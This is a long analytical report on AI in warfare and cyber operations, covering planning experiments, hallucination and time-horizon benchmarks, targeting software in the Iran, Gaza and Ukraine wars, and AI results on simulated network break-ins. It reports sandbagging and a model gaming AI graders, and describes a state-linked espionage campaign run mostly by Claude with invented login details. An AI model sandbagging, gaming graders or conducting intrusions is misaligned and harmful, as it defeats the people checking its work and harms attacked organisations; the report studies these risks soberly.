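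Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need almost 17 hours to check one company's output. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle network programs, wants to keep AI to narrow uses for this reason. He argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that officers using AI this way still have a fairly good sense of what the results should look like. This limit is sensible with present tools, but it would rule out many of the tasks that a much more capable system could do better than the officers.

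In September 2025, DASH-3 covered broader problems, such as moving aircraft whose home base had been damaged or protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes results that look like a reversal. Evaluators judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans passed. The organizers saw no hallucinations.

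In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, explained much of the gap. The organizers had deliberately put the operators under stress and had them work outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written briefings so its software could process them. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff added its effects by hand. DASH-3 was therefore a weak test of the kind of mistake the general had described.

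In DASH-3, however, more than half of the human plans failed, and the failure rate of AI plans means little without that comparison. The machines also coped better with an unfamiliar problem, which skeptics expect to favor people. This is probably mainly because both sides received about 20 pages of background information, including how likely each missile was to defeat a given target, and the best tools retained all of it while the people didn't. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect automation to do well when data is plentiful and judgment is fairly well defined, as was the case here. A real enemy would not provide the background information. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force can carry out.

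### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

The tools in DASH-3 worked from documents. Language models do worse when they answer from memory, and they differ greatly in how often they admit that they don't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions on business, law, health, science, software and other subjects. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as

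wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 50 percent means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, not that half of its answers are false.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) reports rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. One can use these rates and the models' other scores on the test to work out how many answers of each kind to expect from 100 questions.

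| Model | Guessing rate | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share of right and wrong answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65 | about 17 | 21% |

Claude gives the most correct answers, but about a fifth of its assertions are false. The last column matters most to the reader of an intelligence report, because she sees only the assertions. A false statement about an enemy's air defenses can be much worse than a blank, because when she sees a blank she knows to send a drone to look.

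Guessing also does more harm in intelligence work, because the enemy hides the answers. Suppose a model knows the answers to only 20 of 100 questions about an enemy's forces. At Carbon's rate, it would give about 9 false answers. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which would mean about 47 false answers. Both estimates hold only if the models guess as often about missile batteries as about commercial law, which nobody has shown. An analyst would also normally give the model documents to work from, which should reduce guessing.

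Plummer is still right that language models hallucinate, but the rate varies too much between strong models to be a fixed property of the technology. It also doesn't fall steadily with each new model. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate had dropped from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On a revised set of questions, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50 percent and its successor's was 59 percent.

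Recalling facts is a small part of an analyst's work, and few tests cover the rest. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026) contains 5,525 questions with answers drawn from 415 geopolitical and strategic intelligence reports. It can measure how well a model finds an answer in a finished report, whose writers have already decided which sources to believe. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CyberThreat-Eval*, object that analysts rarely get multiple-choice questions. Their test follows the work of people who research computer threats from public sources. These analysts sort incoming material, search more deeply and draft a report. Chen, Feng and colleagues found limitations in the models of the time and describe a system in which experts keep correcting the output.

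The best recent evidence on this kind of work comes from outside intelligence work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the group's standard for its employees.

### How long a task a model can finish

A model that answers single questions well may still lose its way in a job that takes days. The nonprofit METR measures this with what it calls a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which a model succeeds with a given probability, where the length is the time that a human expert needs. The model itself is usually several times faster. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve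 to the results, roughly of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the expert needs, *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, took from METR's report. These two values imply a β of about 0.8. METR publishes no 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short. If the same curve held that far, GPT-5's 99 percent horizon would be about 30 seconds.

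Horizons have grown quickly since then. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. If this model's horizons had the same proportions as GPT-5's, it would have a horizon of a little over two hours at 80 percent reliability and between two and three minutes at 99 percent. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* infers from METR's data that the ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons is not shrinking, though both horizons keep growing.

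In May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Metavert estimates that the 50 percent horizon doubles about every 129 days. At that rate, it would grow from 12 hours in February to roughly 60 hours by December. This projection may be too low if progress has sped up, as METR estimates it has at one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

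The task lengths need careful interpretation. METR's experts come to each task without background, so a "two-hour" task might take less time for someone who already knows the project. Metavert also notes that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16 percent of the apparent successes they examined on tasks longer than eight hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The finding may also mean that splitting a half-hour job into short pieces does little to make each piece more reliable.

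The biggest limit for military purposes is that METR's original tasks have clear goals and results that a program can score. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR released in November 2026, includes longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Planning a campaign is probably more like designing a test than fixing a program, because nobody can run the plan to see whether it works.

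### Fifty steps in a row

Even a rare error can ruin a long job. If a job has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A 50-step job has a 0.5 percent chance of success if each step is 90 percent reliable, a 61 percent chance if each is 99 percent reliable, and a 95 percent chance if each is 99.9 percent reliable. If all 13 steps in the Air Force's planning process were as reliable as the best tool in DASH-3, the finished plan would be sound about 67 percent of the time.

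Human staffs face the same arithmetic, and they get through long jobs by checking each other's work. An agent can do this too. Suppose a checker catches a fraction *d* of failed steps and sends the agent back for one more attempt. The reliability of a step rises from *p* to

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*

With *p* at 90 percent and a perfect checker, one retry raises the chance of success to 99 percent, and a second raises it to 99.9 percent. The table assumes the checker never rejects correct work and each new attempt has the same 90 percent chance of success.

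| Checking and retrying | Reliability per step | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.5% |
| Every error caught, one retry | 99% | 61% |
| Every error caught, two retries | 99.9% | 95% |
| Nine in ten errors caught, two retries | 98.8% | 55% |
| Half of errors caught, two retries | 94.7% | 7% |

An agent that is wrong one time in ten can therefore finish a long job if something reliably catches its errors. The quality of the checker soon matters more than the number of retries. With a checker that catches nine in ten errors, the chance of success rises only to 58 percent, even with unlimited retries.

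Retrying also helps less when a model keeps failing at the same thing. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If one step in a hundred is beyond a model, retrying cannot get it through 50 steps more than 61 percent of the time.

Some military tasks are much easier to check than others. A program can confirm that a supply plan doesn't send more fuel than the trucks can carry, and an agent that writes software can run it to see whether it works. It is harder to tell before an attack whether a vehicle is a decoy, and nobody can retry a missile launch. Agents should therefore be able to complete long planning and software tasks sooner than equally long chains of strikes. The arithmetic can also be too pessimistic, because commanders keep reserves so that one failed step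 doesn't ruin an operation.

Another model is the obvious choice for checking thousands of AI-generated plans, but it may share the weaknesses of the model that wrote them. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else.

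Mowshowitz also warns users about sandbagging, in which a model does worse work than it could. Neither problem is brittleness in the usual sense, and better data on weather or missiles would not fix them. An agent that secretly sandbagged on a strike plan might pass the plan to a checker that is also prone to sandbagging.

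## AI in recent wars: what deployed systems show

Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran, began on February 28, 2026, alongside Israeli strikes. It appears to be the first large war in which a frontier language model was part of the targeting software. Officers had to check the software's suggestions during the war.

### From sensor to strike

That software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that used computer vision to search drone footage. Klare (2026) explains how it works now in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, drawing on a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It suggests targets, gives their coordinates and ranks them by importance. Once an officer selects a target, Maven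 proposes a unit to attack it, a direction of attack and a munition. The officer can order the strike from the same screen and, according to CSIS, follow the result on surveillance feeds. Damage reports go back into the system, which can produce a new target list within minutes.

Claude became part of Maven in late 2024, and accounts of its role differ. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them. Air Force Times adds that Claude drafted legal justifications for strikes. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes it as scanning and summarizing documents. These accounts may be compatible, because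 a model that picks out the radar stations in a thousand reports is summarizing documents but has also nearly produced a target list.

Claude may not have been the only model involved. In a sworn statement, Stanley credited xAI's Grok with helping deliver 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*. He made the statement to help block a lawsuit over pollution from xAI's data centers, so he had a reason to stress Grok's importance. None of these accounts includes the number of suggestions that were wrong or the number that the officers rejected.

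### More targets than missiles

Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude and Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than twice the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Air Force Times reports instead that the software generated hundreds of coordinates and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. If so, many of the first day's targets came from other sources. Tech Brew reports that about 20 people now do target identification that took 2,000 analysts in 2003.

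By the 38th day, the United States had struck about 13,000 targets. Steckler cites an official from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. At that rate, Maven could have processed all 13,000 in under three days.

The actual pace of strikes was far lower, and it fell as the war went on. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by March 11, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Together with the other totals, this implies about 1,000 targets on the first day, 410 a day over the next 11 days and 290 a day after that. So for most of the war, something other than the speed of processing targets limited the pace of strikes.

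The supply of munitions may well have limited the campaign against Iran. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Stanley said the war had shown that the Pentagon needs a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions. In August, the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force and several regional commanders warned Defense Secretary Hegseth that prolonged large-scale operations against Iran were unsustainable and risked weakening defenses elsewhere, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The campaign may also have run short of targets worth hitting. A better language model could have helped choose among targets, but it would not have increased the number of missiles on the ships.

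The effect of the strikes is much less certain than their number. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, testified in May that the campaign had destroyed 90 percent of Iran's defense industrial base. Raw Story's *War leader's rosy Iran testimony just got undercut* relays a CNN report that intelligence assessments showed Iran rebuilding much faster than such statements implied. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* cites reports that Iran could still field up to 70 percent of its prewar mobile missile launchers. That figure is notable because, according to Albergotti, the military designed its AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. But nobody knows how many launchers would have survived a campaign without Maven.

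### The school at Minab

On the first day, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, as parents were hurrying there to take their children home. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times found from satellite images that it had been fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The school had three public entrances, a sports field marked on the asphalt, blue and pink walls, and its own website.

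Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. A July letter from Democratic senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), cites at least 175 deaths, including about 120 children. Air Force Times reports at least 168 deaths, more than 100 of them children under 12, so 168 is the number of children in one account and the minimum total in another. More than 120 days after the attack, the Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no final accounting of what had happened.

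The error went back years. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times report, says that the military's official target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2019, an analyst noticed that the naval facility at Minab seemed to have become a school and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database, so the note never reached the commanders. Analysts reviewed the site several more times, but nobody updated the entry.

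The Decoder also reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The Washington Post found an outdoor play area on the site in images from as early as 2017, so even the old imagery should have shown signs of a school.

Sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets also displayed repeated alerts that the intelligence was years out of date, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Common Dreams, relaying the same report, quotes messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted." Two of the sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they didn't want to delay the target lists for the start of the war. American doctrine also provides for an optional check on the intelligence behind a target, but it is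 unclear whether anyone requested one.

There were also fewer people available to object. Hegseth had cut civilian harm prevention teams by 90 percent, according to Michigan Public (2026). These teams help commanders confirm that targets are military and draw up "no strike" lists that include schools. Air Force Times reports that Central Command's civilian casualty team went from ten people to one.

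By March, a preliminary military inquiry had found that the United States was responsible and that officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, but the Pentagon had not released it by mid-July. According to Cohen, nobody had ordered the usual in-depth review of the intelligence, though one official said the investigation was meant to replace it. The information available in July therefore came mostly from anonymous sources and did not rule out a role for AI.

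### Whether a better model would have caught the error

Nothing reported so far suggests that a model misread a picture or invented the target. A former senior defense official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. The United States has made this kind of mistake without modern AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, an airstrike killed three people at the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA relied on outdated maps and mistook the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency.

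That doesn't rule out a role for Maven or Claude. Klare writes, citing a preliminary assessment, that the school went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. If so, the software passed on an old human error and may have given the school a high priority. The organization had several chances to correct the data but never did, so Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the attack was no "blameless mistake".

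Albergotti thinks AI would probably not have made the error, since an internet search could have revealed the school. The military already had computer vision software that could compare old and new satellite images, but staff normally used it only after a human reviewer noticed something odd. An agent with access to the web and both databases, and orders to look for civilians at every site, would very likely have found the school. This would not have required general AI, since models that existed in February 2026 could read a school's website.

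Someone also had to act on the result, and the commanders had already ignored one set of warnings. But a message that the building is a school, with a link to the school's website, is much harder to dismiss than a message that its file is old, because many files on the list are old.

Better AI could also reduce the time that caution takes. Suppose checking a target by hand takes 20 minutes. Analysts would need about 333 hours to check 1,000 targets, which a commander in a hurry might well refuse. If an agent checked all 1,000 first, found the school and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others, analysts could review every flag in about 17 hours. "Expediency" would then be a much weaker excuse. Some targeting experts hope for a similar automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps.

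Time-saving software would help only if the army used the time to check its targets. If it used the time to add more targets, it would have more errors to catch. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Better software would ease that shortage but also give the Pentagon another reason not to fix it.

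### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

Israel's use of AI in Gaza shows how cursory human review can become when a system identifies targets quickly. Alnajar takes the main figures from King's book. Israel had been finding 50 to 100 targets a year. Its Gospel system raised this to 100 a day, and Lavender raised it to 428. Officers had 20 seconds to confirm that a target was male before authorizing a strike.

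At that speed, one officer could approve all 428 in under two and a half hours. The check could reveal that the system had listed a woman by mistake, but not that it had wrongly identified a man as a fighter.

King cites Gaza to support his view that AI assists people in war rather than automating it. Even when commanders defer to a machine, he argues, "that is a collective human choice". Alnajar replies that officers working at this speed only ratified what the algorithm had already selected. Both have a point, but about different people. Whoever decided that 20 seconds was enough made a judgment about how many wrongful deaths to risk, which left little for the officers applying the rule to judge. Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory predicts this pattern when an organization can specify its judgment in advance.

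A more accurate system would misidentify fewer people, but someone would still have to decide how many errors to accept. Greater accuracy might also weaken the human check further, because officers who rarely find a mistake have less reason to look for one. Witnesses at a September 2026 congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

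The daily totals are also a poor measure of military value. An army can lengthen its target list by finding more enemies, accepting weaker evidence or including less important people, and the total would look the same in each case.

### Drones and camouflage in Ukraine

Maven did not yet include language models when it reached Ukraine. *NYT* (York, 2024), a summary of New York Times reporting, describes mixed results, as the Americans struggled to get "21st-century data into 19th-century trenches". Ukraine used a version without the most sensitive American intelligence. An American general called the war "our laboratory", and Pentagon officials concluded from it that they needed a very different system of military satellites.

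The clearest measured benefit of AI in Ukraine comes from drone navigation, a relatively simple technology. Steckler cites a March 2025 CSIS report that found AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, though their precision remained low. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army would need to launch about 133 drones instead of 667 for 100 to reach their targets. One Ukrainian company sells its guidance modules for $300 per drone.

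This is a large effect from a weak form of AI, which counts against any claim that AI must be very intelligent to matter in war. But AI guidance helps mainly because the enemy jams the radio link between drone and pilot, and both armies also solve that problem with a simple alternative, a long fiber-optic cable connecting the two.

The most capable models can't easily run on these drones. According to Steckler, the best object detectors that run on small onboard computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, and models that reason about what they see are too slow for combat. This limit may not last, because smaller and more efficient models would ease it.

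Soldiers on both sides also hide their equipment well. The drone maker Ihor Matviyuk told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because of camouflage. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a person, partly to protect civilians. Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times also leaves that decision to a person. The developers don't present this practice as permanent, though skeptics could cite it as evidence that machines can't be trusted with the decision. Matviyuk wants to rely on human operators "less and less", and companies like his would probably hand more of the work to software that could tell a farmer from a soldier and a tank from a plywood copy.

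### Eight obstacles to adoption

Steckler's case study of autonomous drones identified eight kinds of obstacle that slow the US military's adoption of AI. The examples below come from his paper, except the one on testing, which comes from Kane and Chaudhry. The last column gives a rough assessment that is not from either source.

| Obstacle | Example | Would better AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry the computers that the best models need | Largely, if capable models become small enough |
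| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones until 2025, although some units had stopped taking the drones to war | No |
| Bureaucratic processes | A single office has run the F-35 fighter program since 2001, yet costs grew by $250 billion | Slightly, by speeding up paperwork |
| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drone | No |
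| Industrial challenges | Builders of unmanned ships compete with AI data centers for the same engines | Partly, over several years |
| Testing and evaluation | The Pentagon requires adoption of frontier models within 30 days of release but lacks the capacity to evaluate them | Partly, though a more capable model also needs more testing |
| Integration | Drones in large numbers require new doctrine, training and supply chains | Partly, in planning the changes |
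| Oversight | Commanders have to remain accountable for the use of force | No, because this is a choice about responsibility |

The history of the Apache helicopter and the Shadow drone shows how an organization can waste a promising technology. In Iraq in 2006, a task force that combined helicopters with drones raised its mission success rate from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent, according to the brigade commander. The Army later treated drones mainly as extra eyes for helicopter pilots and chose an aging model because it was familiar. Steckler's own squadron won an award partly for its dedication to the program. Commanders with the same incentives would have decided how to use a more intelligent drone.

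His paper also contains a counterexample. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for a cheap attack drone that copies Iran's Shahed. The drone was in combat less than a year later. The Pentagon can therefore move quickly when a design is simple, the supplier is small and the need is obvious.

Software spreads faster than hardware. All US combatant commands now use Maven, and they also use it for logistics, supply chains and budget data, according to Defense One. During the Iran campaign, Maven's unclassified use rose 38 percent and its classified use 89 percent from one month to the next, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense. The Pentagon as a whole claims that its AI use has grown 1,775 percent. But Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reports that fewer than half of the Pentagon's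 employees use AI and that the quality of the resulting work is unproven. A shortage of computing power may slow growth, according to DefenseScoop.

Evaluation has lagged behind use. In May, the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry write that it did not expand its testing staff or legal capacity to match. It also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. The skeptics' claim that armies adopt technology slowly therefore needs some qualification. The Pentagon quickly gave thousands of users a new model but has been much slower to work out how far to trust it and what to change because of it.

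### No campaign without AI for comparison

Maven's contribution to the result of the war against Iran is impossible to isolate because there is no equivalent war without Maven to compare it with. The comparison with 2003 is weak because the enemy, the weapons and the aims were different. American planners had also been preparing targets in Iran for decades, and some of the speed on the first day probably came from that work and not from AI. Israel was attacking at the same time and had struck 3,400 targets of its own by March 11.

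The people who know most about the campaign also have reasons to slant their accounts. Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI programs, described Maven at a conference held by its vendor, Palantir. Damage assessments may also be under political pressure. Cohen recalls that the Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 2025 that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, contradicting President Trump. The White House was angry with the agency's leaders, and the agency's director later lost his job. Officials can count targets without embarrassing anyone, which may be one reason figures on speed are much easier to find than figures on effect.

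Even with these gaps, the wars are good evidence for the premise that faster targeting doesn't bring victory by itself. That premise would also hold for a much stronger model doing the same job. Even with a perfect target list, strikes would have depended on limited missile stocks, and Iranian crews would still have dug out the sites that American bombs had buried.

The evidence for brittleness depends more on the AI being weak than the evidence from the data failure at Minab does. Ukrainian camouflage defeats present detectors, but a better detector might see through it until the Russians and Ukrainians improved their methods. The failure at Minab had almost nothing to do with weak AI, since the information existed and a current model could have found it.

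In these wars, people used AI only to rank targets, summarize documents and steer drones. They set the aims, planned the campaigns and decided what to build themselves. The wars therefore offer almost no evidence about an AI agent that runs a campaign or designs weapons. Such an agent could work on problems that Maven did not address, including the shortage of missiles.

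## Cyber operations and intelligence: measured skill and observed attacks

An agent that breaks into computer networks attacks software, so it doesn't need missiles, new hardware or pictures of enemy tanks. Much of that software is commercial code used all over the world, which a general model has read about at length in training. An attempt to get into a machine usually works or fails within seconds, and the agent can then try something else. Developers can use the same feedback in training, since a program can check whether an attack succeeded. The objection that AI needs too much data is therefore weaker here than anywhere else in war, and agents can fix many of their own mistakes by retrying. Skeptics have to rely on their other premises, that organizations are slow and that opponents fight back.

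### Simulated break-ins

Epoch AI warns against conflating vulnerability discovery, which means finding a weakness in a program, with exploit development, which means turning that weakness into a working attack. To take over a whole network, an agent needs some of both skills and has to carry out a plan over many steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break through.

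In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, is much better protected. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defense agency, reviewed the design. The earlier ranges had a weak path built in for models to find, but this one had none. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models nevertheless got through in every completed run. The table adds results for the older ranges from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

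| Model | Range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Solutions also became faster and cheaper between the last two models. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and $429 of computing, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive said the institute had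 expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the caveats. OpenAI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Twelve successes in twelve runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent (0.78¹² is about 0.05). And all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they provide little evidence about how the model would do on a differently built one.

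AISI also measures time horizons for cyber tasks, much as METR does for software in general. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of task models could finish with 80 percent reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. At one doubling every 4.7 months, reaching eight hours would take nearly two years. Yet Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5, solved all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and AISI relied partly on experts' guesses about how long the tasks take people. AISI says its test can no longer properly measure the best models.

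Progress looks less even in the developers' own reports. Anthropic found in June that Mythos 5 was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks such as exploit development but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers its September models, says Mythos 5.1 equaled or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's cyber tests. So after the jump in April, Anthropic's next releases improved less, while OpenAI's models went from no successes on Zero Energy to a perfect record within one generation.

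### What the models still fail at

The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra against its predecessor on separate skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these average success rates:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Evasion hardly improved, and it matters a great deal to armies and spies. A criminal who attacks a thousand companies can still succeed if most of them notice, but a state that wants to disable one air defense network at a set time usually has to stay undetected, because the enemy may otherwise disconnect the network or change its plans. If an operation had to get past three challenges like Irregular's, with independent results, it would stay hidden only about 14 percent of the time (0.52³).

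Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target by GPT-6 Astra, the same model that beat Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs. The word "hardened" evidently covers a wide range of defenses. OpenAI also uses it to define a "Critical" cyber capability. A model qualifies if it can either develop attacks on many hardened, critical real-world systems using zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker), or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a stated goal. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at this level. Irregular's result is a reason to doubt that a model at this level can break into every system.

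Old flaws are also much easier for a model than new ones. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes ExploitBench as a test of whether a model can develop a complete exploit for a given vulnerability. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 percent on the original test but 39 percent on a version rebuilt from flaws less than three months old. The model may have seen discussions of the older flaws in training, or the recent ones may be harder. Either way, this is a mild form of brittleness, but it is not very reassuring to defenders because exploiting 39 percent of new flaws would still produce many working attacks.

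### Safeguards and open models

The public versions of these models refuse many requests for help with attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But such safeguards don't stop a government that has its own model, and a company can't enforce them on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

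The Chinese company Moonshot therefore tried to remove the skill itself by taking material on cyberattacks out of the training data for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the filtering undid about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the knowledge that helps a model attack software probably also helps it write and repair software, and no developer wants to remove that knowledge.

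In 2025, open models were six to ten months behind the best closed models on AISI's cyber tests, and the gap had narrowed by February 2026. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict how soon open models will match the April jump. If the 2025 lag held, a state or criminal group without its own laboratory would have the abilities of the Astra models by the second half of 2027.

### Intrusions outside the laboratory

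Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first well-documented espionage campaign carried out mostly by AI. Hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people intervened at only a few decision points. The hackers got into a small number of the targets. Claude also invented some login details and presented public information as secret, so someone had to check its results.

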